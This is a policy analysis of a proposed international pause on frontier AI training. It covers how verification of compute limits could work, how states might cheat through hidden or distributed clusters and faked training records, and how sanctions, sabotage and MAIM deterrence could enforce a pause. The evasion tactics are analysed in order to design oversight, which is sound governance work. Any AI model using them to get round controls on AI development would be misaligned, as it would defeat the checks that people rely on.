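The MIRI agreement has no article on how it should end. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending it: years of success in solving alignment problems, a scientific consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under international monitoring. They don't say how many years of success would be enough, or who would decide that a consensus existed. In practice, training would restart when both the United States and China agreed to raise the limit.

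Older treaties are little help in deciding how a halt should end. Finke examined agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that listed conditions that would end the whole treaty once met. Most only explain how a single country can leave.

Finke also compares several possible conditions for lifting the limit. A period without AI accidents would be easy to observe, but it would reveal little about more powerful models, and someone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause an accident deliberately. Progress in safety research would be more relevant but harder to measure. In one test Finke describes, people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A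 treaty that relied on the first result would have lifted its limit too early.

Finke would create a body to develop the conditions during a five-year pause, because nobody can yet write good ones. The conditions would have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on them by the end of the pause, they could extend it by two years or end it. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

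As with a Security Council resolution, the default matters most if governments disagree. The MIRI limit would stay in force, whereas Finke's pause would lapse after five years.

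## How would anyone know that a country was cheating?

To check that a rival has stopped frontier training, a government has to find the rival's AI chips and learn how they are being used. The rival could cheat by misusing chips it has declared or by hiding others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cheating government would choose the route where it was least likely to be caught, so strong checks on one route would not make up for weak checks on the other.

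*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 survey by Akash Wasil and others, divides the methods into those that need little or no help from the suspected country, those that need access to its sites, and those that need special rules for hardware. Customs records, satellite images and informants can already help find chips. Most of the equipment needed to show what a chip has computed does not exist yet.

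### The chip supply chain

A few companies control the main steps in making an advanced AI chip. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the processor with data. Scher (2025) guesses in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories produce all the processors for these chips.

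Inspectors at those factories could record each chip's serial number and follow the chip through testing and packaging to the data centre that bought it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think this would keep new chips out of secret sites if production were also halted at any factory that inspectors could not track. A hidden factory for frontier chips would be too large and complicated to build today, but that could change if simpler chips became good enough to train a dangerous model.

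No international body keeps a count of AI chips, and the number of uncounted chips is growing fast. Researchers often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia alone will ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about as many as the whole world had at the end of 2025.

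### Sales records and smuggled chips

Investigators have to start with paperwork to trace chips that have already left the factory. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), describe a register in which owners would list their chips and locations and update the entry at every sale. Without one, researchers combine company accounts, customs data and news reports. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier chips, of which researchers traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. They think better research could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Data centres are harder to find. Epoch AI had identified the data centres holding just 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large ones.

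Smuggling shows how easily chips can go unrecorded. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the chips that court cases and news reports describe as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then corrects for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. Their medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, roughly agree. But the first method depends heavily on a guess, informed by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators detect about a quarter of the smuggling.

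Other records point the same way without settling the total:

- **Trade statistics.** China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.
- **Online listings.** CNAS (2025), a Washington research group, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. They implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though the sellers' figures were unreliable.
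- **Shipping and purchasing documents.** C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. They were worth only $13.4 million, so such documents are better at revealing routes than quantities.

Investigators can also compare the paperwork with a physical count. According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A register with regular inspections could find gaps like this, although the gap does not prove that the other 50,000 chips went to China.

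### Location checks

A trusted server could test a chip's location by sending it a message that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Kuala Lumpur could confirm that a chip sold to Malaysia had not gone to China. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer.

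In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that lets data-centre operators check where their chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress earlier that year, would require location checks on exported chips.

Such checks would not find a chip that its owner had disconnected, though inspectors would have a reason to visit if it stayed offline for long. Scher and colleagues warn that owners could also decline to update the firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. Foreigners can also use a chip without moving it. Fortune (2025), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home.

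### Satellite images and electricity records

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power and give off so much heat. Scher compares the electricity use of one H100 chip to that of an average home. Ten thousand of them need about 10 megawatts, and removing the heat takes tall cooling towers or large chillers. These look out of place beside a building of 2,000 square metres, which is all the space the chips need. But a site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of cooling units found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

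Koopmanschap and Barten report that in 2025 Joshua Clymer tested software that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. This is one small study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* combines satellite images, company statements and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that a data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. But satellite images cannot show what the chips are computing.

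Electricity records are less distinctive. A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's help, which a cheating government could block.

A government that wanted to hide a data centre could put it underground or inside a factory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger size would be hard to hide. More efficient chips will make computing power easier to hide. Nvidia claims that its Rubin design does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation, so a building using under 10 megawatts will be able to hold far more computing power.

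### How much a hidden cluster could do

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If training uses 40 per cent of this capacity, 10,000 such chips complete about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. One thousand chips need about 290 days.

| Chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Power | Visible from above? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 100 MW | Yes, unless hidden with great effort |
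| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 MW | Usually, unless hidden |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 1 MW | Hard to tell from other buildings |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 0.1 MW | No |

If inspectors visited a declared site every 90 days on a known timetable, its owner could complete the 29-day run between two visits. One surprise visit at a random time in those 90 days would have about a one in three chance of interrupting it. Inspectors would therefore have to stay at the site, or the chips would have to keep records that outlast the run. The 290-day run would overlap with at least three quarterly visits, but only if the inspectors knew the site existed.

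The size of the limit matters as much as the timetable. A hidden site would need roughly 10,000 chips to exceed a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP within a month, and satellites have a fair chance of finding a site that big. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, 1,000 chips would be enough, and a site that small is much harder to find.

The number of smuggled chips is large by comparison. One per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate is 6,600 H100-equivalents, which could complete 10²⁵ FLOP in 44 days. The chips went to many buyers and do not prove that a secret cluster exists. China does not prohibit their sale, so the authorities had little reason to look for them. Under a pause, China would have to add them to the register.

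A country that cheated would also need time to train a frontier model. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would take more than nine months to match the 10²⁶ FLOP of the largest training runs, which would give other governments time to find it. Better algorithms would shorten that time.

### Inspectors inside the data centre

Inspectors on site can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register, and look for cables leading to undeclared equipment. They can also confirm that a machine is off, which is much easier than confirming what a running machine is doing. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that operators switch off any chips whose work inspectors cannot verify, with continued checks that the chips stay off. Governments could therefore verify a complete shutdown at known sites with present methods, but people would lose the use of existing AI models.

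If the chips keep running, inspectors need a record of the work. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed the first detailed design:

1. At random moments, on average once every ten days, each chip takes a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. It stores a hash, a short code that would be different if the model were different.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.
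3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips for tampering and collect the hashes. The developer must produce a transcript that accounts for each one.

Inspectors can check a small sample of chips because a large training run leaves traces on many of them. Shavit assumed a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would then have to examine 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA has.

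In Shavit's formula, the sample grows in proportion to the number of chips and their speed, and shrinks as the forbidden run gets bigger. The same world would need about 2,300 inspectors with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and about 4,600 with 20 million chips. The design's guarantee applies only to runs that reach at least twice the limit, so it doesn't cover runs just over the limit.

Shavit found no simple way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and so had to exempt some chips. The system would also miss chips without the necessary security features.

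### Checking a training record

A developer could invent an innocent-looking transcript of a training run. Repeating the whole run to check it would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would repeat randomly chosen pieces. For each piece, they would start from one saved version of the model, train it with the declared data and code, and check whether the result matched the next saved version. If 5 per cent of the pieces were false, inspectors who checked 60 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

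That calculation assumes that every false piece fails the check. In practice, the same computation can give slightly different results when it is repeated, so inspectors must allow small differences, and a cheat might hide forbidden work within that margin. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop tests for deliberately misleading code and data.

Even an accurate transcript can be incomplete. Suppose a company with 10,000 chips reports work that uses 25 per cent of their capacity, but the chips run at 40 per cent. The undeclared work, using 15 per cent of capacity, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 77 days. Inspectors could use power meters to look for the difference if they knew how much electricity the declared work should use. Engineers would have to develop reliable models of electricity use for each type of chip and task.

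*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that aggregate figures, such as a model's training FLOP or the share of chips used for training, reveal too little to prevent covert development. If so, inspectors would need to know more about the models and how people used them, which would worsen the conflict with secrecy.

### Devices that record or limit chip use

Recording devices could be part of the chip or separate from it. On the chip, a feature called secure boot lets only approved system software run. That software could keep the logs Shavit wanted, or stop the chip from working when its licence expired. Many chips already have some form of secure boot, but they were not designed to resist a hostile government that owns them and has unlimited time to take them apart.

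Another difficulty is that countries may not trust the manufacturer. Chinese officials might suspect that an American chip contained a secret way in, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) says that nobody can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. New on-chip features would also take several years to spread through the world's data centres.

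Separate devices avoid some of these problems. A network tap copies the data passing between chips, and a power sensor measures how heavily the chips are being used. Neither needs the most advanced manufacturing, so rival governments could build the devices together or test them thoroughly. Harack and colleagues think such devices might be produced and installed in as little as several months of focused work, but they acknowledge many open questions about the cost and difficulty of doing this on a large scale.

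Other devices could limit what chips do. Scher describes dividing the chips into groups of, say, 64, with only slow connections between groups. Each group could still run an existing model for customers, but a large training run would be very inefficient because the groups could not exchange updates quickly. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken this restriction.

Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every problem they identified. But both studies describe what engineers might build, and neither reports a full system that has withstood an attack by a capable state.

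### Evaluators, interviews, whistleblowers and spies

People can reveal a secret project that instruments miss. Evaluators who work inside a laboratory, as the SAFE AI Act would require, can read plans and code, talk to researchers and notice when a team stops coming to the office. They would be well placed to detect research that uses few chips. But they would not see a project at another site, and a foreign government might not believe evaluators who worked for the host government.

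Inspectors could also interview staff separately and look for contradictions. Baker and colleagues regard interviews as simple and well tested in other fields, but their value depends on how well people lie. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could easily abuse them.

A larger project is more likely to produce a whistleblower. If each person had an independent 1 per cent chance per year of informing, a project with 20 people would have an 18 per cent chance of exposure within a year, and one with 200 people an 87 per cent chance. If fear reduced each person's chance of informing to 0.1 per cent, the larger project's chance of exposure would fall to 18 per cent. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for years despite its huge staff. Whistleblowers would need a safe way to reach an international body, and probably a promise of asylum for their families.

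Intelligence agencies already intercept messages, recruit informants and break into computers without anyone's consent. But they seldom want to reveal how they know something, so other governments may have to take an accusation on trust. Harack and colleagues would use evidence from people to support the technical checks, but would not base an agreement on it alone.

### The hardest cases

A register of existing chips would begin with each government's declaration, which the others would have reason to doubt. Scher and colleagues expect Washington and Beijing each to assume that the other was hiding chips. Inspectors could compare declarations with factory and sales records, but they would also have to account for broken and scrapped chips. An error of 1 per cent in a count of 20 million would be 200,000 chips, enough for 20 clusters of 10,000.

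Inspectors at TSMC could not count the AI chips that China makes for itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, but a hidden cluster needs only a small fraction of Huawei's. China would have to admit inspectors to its memory factories and to SMIC, which makes processors for Huawei.

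Counting memory may be a better way to estimate Huawei's chip production, because memory supply limits it. The foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled makes past output harder to reconstruct. Chinese chips are easier to find once they are running, though, because they use more power for the same computing. By Epoch AI's figures, the Horinger site gets fewer than 500 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, about half as many as a site full of H100s would.

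**A country could try to hide training by spreading it over many sites.** Ten hidden sites with 1,000 chips each could in principle do the same work as one site with 10,000, and each would look like an ordinary commercial building. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on chips spread over three continents. This showed that the method works, but the run took roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP, far less than a frontier model, so it didn't show that the method works at the frontier. Harack and colleagues assume, to be safe, that it will, and therefore want checks on small data centres too. Intelligence agencies could look for the constant traffic between sites.

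Some of the research that MIRI's plan would ban needs little compute, and Scher calls verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points. The draft agreement relies on interviews, informants and intelligence. As an indirect check, inspectors who monitor medium-sized training runs would also look for methods that are not on the approved list, because an unfamiliar method suggests that somebody has done forbidden research. A country could evade this check by using the method only in a secret run.

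A government may refuse inspectors at a military base for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from other secret equipment, so that inspectors can visit one without seeing the other. They also suggest research into housing data centres in sealed containers. Inspectors would check and seal each container, and the armed forces could then move it to an undisclosed place while its instruments kept sending data. Nobody has shown that this would work. Rules on how weapons use AI would remain hard to verify even after five years of preparation.

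### Checking a model without seeing it

Inspectors who can see enough to detect cheating may also be able to steal a model's parameters or training code. It may be easier to overcome the fear that an enemy would use a list of data centres to choose targets. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Harack and colleagues propose that computers do the most sensitive checks in a neutral data centre, which the rival governments would build, inspect and guard together:

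1. While a model is training, the hardware produces cryptographic commitments. These are short codes, like Shavit's hashes, that fix the contents of the data, code and parameters without revealing them.
2. The developer later sends the actual files to the neutral data centre in encrypted form.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the codes, so the developer cannot substitute a harmless model.
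4. The computers run the agreed tests, which may include repeating part of the training.
5. Only a short result leaves the building, such as "pass" or "fail".

The short result protects the developer because a pass or a fail is a single bit, far too little to reveal a large model's parameters, which can take up eight trillion bits. The inspecting government can also keep its test questions secret so that the developer cannot train a model to pass them. But the developer must then trust that the hidden tests do only what the agreement allows. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides first examine the program that runs the tests, and that this program block any direct access to the parameters.

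Some of the technology exists. Confidential computing, a feature of several recent AI chips, hides data from the machine's owner while a program runs and produces a signed record of which program it was. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group, to run confidential safety evaluations. Baker and colleagues expect that determined attackers could break the current versions. The participants in the pilot wanted it to succeed, but a government would have a strong motive to attack the system if it could get a rival's best model that way.

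Whoever controlled the territory where the neutral data centre stood could seize it. The centre would also need enough chips to repeat parts of very large training runs, so it would itself require close supervision. Governments could put fewer secrets at risk by automating routine checks and calling in human inspectors only after an unexplained result. Baker and colleagues propose starting with a request for clarification, then a narrow investigation, then more intrusive checks. If doubts remained, inspectors could demand that the data centre under investigation stop work temporarily. Each step takes time, and a developer with 10,000 chips could complete the example run in 29 days.

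## What could be done to a country that cheats or refuses to join?

Once inspectors or spies have exposed a forbidden training run, other governments have to stop it quickly, because 10,000 chips can finish a large run in about a month. They have more legal options against a country that cheats than against one that never joined. When a state breaks a treaty, the states it has injured may suspend some of their duties towards it, if their response is proportionate and does not involve force. A country that never signed has broken no promise, so others may withhold only what they do not owe it, such as exports and aid. The Security Council could impose binding penalties on either, unless a permanent member vetoed them.

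| Response | Who may lawfully decide | How soon it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ending shared benefits | The treaty's members or governing body | Days |
| Stopping sales of chips and equipment | Each exporting government | At once for new chips, but not for chips already delivered |
| Sanctions on trade, banks and travel | Each government for its own companies, or the Security Council for all states | Days to impose, often years to change a policy |
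| Sabotage | Hardly anyone, without the Security Council's authority | Hours to weeks, after long preparation |
| Military force | The Security Council, or a state defending itself against an armed attack | Hours to days |

### Benefits that a cheat would lose

Scher and colleagues suggest attracting countries to their agreement by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A treaty body could cut off a cheating country's access to shared data centres within a day, at no risk to any government. This would hurt a country that rents its computing abroad but would hardly affect the United States or China, which have their own chips.

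Promises of security are harder to believe. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 in return for an end to its isolation, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government. North Korean officials cite Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but Russia later invaded. A government asked to give up frontier AI might trust benefits that arrive every year more than a promise of future protection.

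### Denying chips and equipment

A government can restrict its own exports without anyone's permission. The United States also restricts exports of many chips made abroad with American tools or software.

American export controls on China are the best evidence of what denying a country chips achieves. After the first rules of October 2022, Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that it could still sell, and Washington took a year to restrict those too. In April 2025 it stopped sales of another weakened chip, the H20, but allowed them again that summer. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for the stronger H200 case by case. Smugglers supplied about a third of China's AI computing power. China still has far less computing power than the United States, but Wildeford and Delaney estimate in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it is only about six months behind in AI. The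 controls seem to have limited China's computing power without giving the United States a long lead.

China has also shown that a large country can retaliate. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks, China and the United States agreed to suspend their newest restrictions for a year.

Cutting off chip supplies is therefore most useful against a country that has few chips and cannot make its own. It could keep such a country from ever reaching the frontier, but a country that already has a large stock could finish a prohibited training run before the shortage mattered.

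### Trade and financial sanctions

Gary Hufbauer and colleagues studied about 200 uses of economic sanctions since the First World War and judged that about a third at least partly succeeded. When the aim was a modest change of policy, about half did, but giving up frontier AI would be more than a modest change for a country that expected to lead in it. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 successes from an earlier edition of the study and accepted only five, mainly because force or other causes explained the rest. Both counts may understate the power of sanctions, because some governments give way to the threat alone.

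The delay before sanctions work is a bigger problem for a pause. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006. Iran accepted the main limits more than eight years later, in July 2015, after Western sanctions had roughly halved its oil exports.

The 2015 agreement with Iran included a way around the veto. If one of the parties reported a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so a permanent member's veto would bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI agreement could copy this rule with a much shorter deadline, but the permanent members would have to accept it in advance, and each government would still have to apply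 the sanctions.

### Sabotage and military force

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also act just before an attack, when it has no time for any other response. A training run that might produce a dangerous model in several months does not meet that condition. Corrupting a rival's software might not count as force but would still usually be unlawful interference, and destroying its equipment would probably count as force.

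In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an unfinished Iraqi reactor, rejecting its claim of self-defence. The United States also claimed self-defence when it bombed Iran in June 2025, and the Council adopted no resolution against it. The difference is due more to the United States' veto power than to any change in the law.

Attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007, but Iraq responded to an Israeli raid in 1981 with a larger, secret programme. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet malware against Iran's enrichment plant around 2010. It affected about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025).

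An AI project might recover faster. If saboteurs damage a model during training, its developer can go back to the last good copy. Bombs can destroy a data centre, but not the copies of a model stored elsewhere or the knowledge of the people who built it. MIRI describes exercises in which players acting as the United States and China kept sabotaging each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed the work but did not stop it, though a few games are weak evidence of what real agencies could do.

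### When does the threat of punishment deter?

Suppose a country gains 10 if it cheats and goes unpunished, loses 30 if it cheats and others punish it, and gets 0 if it obeys. If the chance of punishment is *p*, its expected gain from cheating is 10(1 − *p*) − 30*p*, or 10 − 40*p*. The threat of punishment deters it only if *p* exceeds 25 per cent.

The chance of punishment, *p*, is the chance that a violation is detected multiplied by the chance that other countries then act. If inspectors detect 80 per cent of violations but governments act on only 30 per cent of those, *p* is 24 per cent, which is just too low to deter cheating.

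| Chance of detection | Chance that others then act | Chance of punishment | Expected gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 24% | 0.4 |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | −2 |
| 80% | 50% | 40% | −6 |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 6 |

The last row could describe a permanent member of the Security Council. It can veto UN penalties, so it faces only those that other governments impose on their own. If they act in one case out of ten, even perfect inspection cannot deter it unless the penalty rises from 30 to more than 90. Scher lists political will first among the things missing from MIRI's plan.

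Automatic penalties, like the trade bans on uncertified states, would depend less on political will. In the first row, a shared benefit worth just over 0.5 would be enough to deter cheating if the country lost it whenever inspectors detected a violation.

The calculation assumes that punishment takes away the prize. If sanctions hurt but training continues, the cheating country keeps its gain of 10, and the chance of punishment must exceed 33 per cent to deter it. The calculation also assumes that the prize is modest. If success were worth 1,000, the chance of punishment would have to exceed 97 per cent. A country that gained decisive power could also prevent others from punishing it, so they would have to stop the project before it succeeded.

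*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains mathematically why nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to the AI race. In a nuclear standoff, the more destructive a war would be, the more a country must expect to gain before it strikes first, because its victim can strike back. In the paper's model, the loser of the AI race cannot strike back, and a country does not make a catastrophe less likely by waiting.

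Leaders might still hold back from such a prize. MIRI notes that cautious leaders may refuse to gamble a huge investment on a project that will probably fail, even if the average return looks good. Scher points out that a superintelligence nobody can control would destroy its makers too. This would deter only governments that believed it, since one that trusted its own engineers to keep control would still see a prize to win.

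### Protective actions in the MIRI draft

Under Article XI of the MIRI agreement, a country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

Article XII allows any member to take those actions without waiting for the council if it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in breach of the agreement's limits, or is about to. Except in an emergency, the member should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. After that, it may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb the hardware.

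Under the draft, such an attack must be necessary and proportionate, and must spare civilians where practical. The attacker must publicly name its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or overthrow the government. Other members promise not to retaliate against a measured attack or treat it as a provocation. The council reviews each action afterwards. The rules also apply to countries that never joined or have left.

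This arrangement stops a veto from blocking emergency action, but it also removes most of the restraint on the attacker. The United States or China could bomb a harmless data centre by mistake and then block the council from criticising the attack. The earlier *If Anyone Builds It* draft would let a majority of the 15-member council make that criticism.

The article's legal basis is also doubtful. It says that the speed of the threat may justify pre-emptive self-defence under Article 51, which stretches the Charter's wording a long way. Members cannot change the Charter's rules for a country that never joined their agreement, and that country has not promised to refrain from retaliating. Members have arguably consented to an attack in advance, but a government under attack would surely withdraw its consent.

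Scher and colleagues acknowledge that treaties usually leave such threats unstated. They spell them out because they consider deterrence essential and want every government to understand the consequences. They cite as one precedent the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998, after Iraq had obstructed inspectors. That case also counts against their argument, since the inspectors left just before the attack and did not return for almost four years.

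### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Rival countries might also restrain each other through threats alone. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI able to dominate it. The threatened power would first sabotage the project secretly, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the rival's data centres. If both sides expected this, neither would try to race ahead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff may be the default, but says it would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects clearly and sabotage them.

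The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. Under MAIM, a state would instead attack an AI project before it was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM therefore doesn't depend on surviving a first strike or knowing who carried out an attack.

Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project depends on knowing what the rival is doing, and spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington could also mistake that for a rush to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to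 superintelligence has this problem, and that the threat of sabotage gives rivals a reason to accept inspections. MIRI finds the second argument circular, because a state would have to make threats about work it cannot yet see in order to gain the right to inspect it.

Hendrycks and his co-authors would treat fully automated AI research as a red line that justifies sabotage. MIRI thinks this line comes too late and that a developer could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They add that vague threats can work, since nobody has taken down the American power grid by cyberattack even though the United States has never said exactly what would trigger retaliation. But unlike a national blackout, which everyone would notice, automation arrives gradually, so it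 would be hard to say when a rival should have intervened.

**Escalation.** Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can also deter sabotage. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit in advance to penalties, such as sanctions, for attacks on its AI infrastructure. Such a commitment would weaken the threat of sabotage on which MAIM depends.

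Hendrycks and Khoja expect small early attacks to serve as warnings and leave time to negotiate. Even a government determined to race would have to divert money from research to protecting its data centres. However, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if this protection kept out spies and hackers, a rival could attack only with missiles, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM would work against an American lead. This is the product of three probabilities: a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China would then carry out attacks serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down in response.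 The three figures are personal judgements, but they show how a plan can probably fail even when each step is plausible.

A treaty could repair some of these weaknesses. MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, when a country makes advanced chips or concentrates them in data centres, activities that rivals can see. A compute limit with inspectors would also let rivals see what is happening, so the threat of sabotage is more promising as support for a treaty than as a substitute for one.

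Some of the critics would protect AI programmes instead. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's programmes, and to hide, disperse and defend their own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience to deter conflict, without slowing American progress. Either plan might prevent a war over AI, but treaty inspectors would struggle to find data centres that a government had hidden and dispersed for safety.

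### A violator with nuclear weapons

A threat to openly bomb data centres in the United States, China or Russia would not be credible, because nobody could be sure that the response would stay limited. Since 2022, NATO governments have armed Ukraine and frozen much of Russia's foreign reserves, but have refused to fight Russian forces directly. They would probably be just as careful about using force to stop a training run.

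Which steps are credible depends on the violator's economy. North Korea has nuclear weapons but no advanced chip industry, so denying it chips could be enough. China would be harder to punish because it makes some of its own chips and can retaliate by withholding rare earths. The United States would be even harder to punish. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could stop supplying its AI industry with machines, processors and memory, but all three rely on American military protection. Other capable countries could also respond to a violation by China or the United States by resuming their own frontier work, which would end the pause.

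Covert sabotage is more plausible than bombing, because the victim can choose to keep quiet about it. But the sabotaged data centre may also serve hospitals and military commanders, and a government that lost contact with its forces might think a larger attack had begun. Delaney therefore suggests that countries preferring MAIM to a race should build AI data centres away from cities and critical military sites.

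Countries could also set up penalties before any dispute. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's registered chips, and hardware locks that need regular approval from several countries. They also suggest placing important data centres in third countries, which could seize them. None of these requires an attack on a nuclear power's territory. But a government could use the switch in an unrelated crisis, or remove it from its own chips. China and the United States would be reluctant to give a rival such power over computers their economies depended on.

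Enforcement could cause a war worse than the breach. Suppose a forbidden project has a 15 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe, and a military strike would halve that chance. If a nuclear war would be equally bad, the strike does more harm than good if its risk of starting one is above 7.5 per cent. If there is an even chance that the suspected project exists, the limit falls to 3.75 per cent. If the catastrophe would be ten times as bad as a nuclear war, because it would kill everyone, the limit for a confirmed project rises to 75 per cent.

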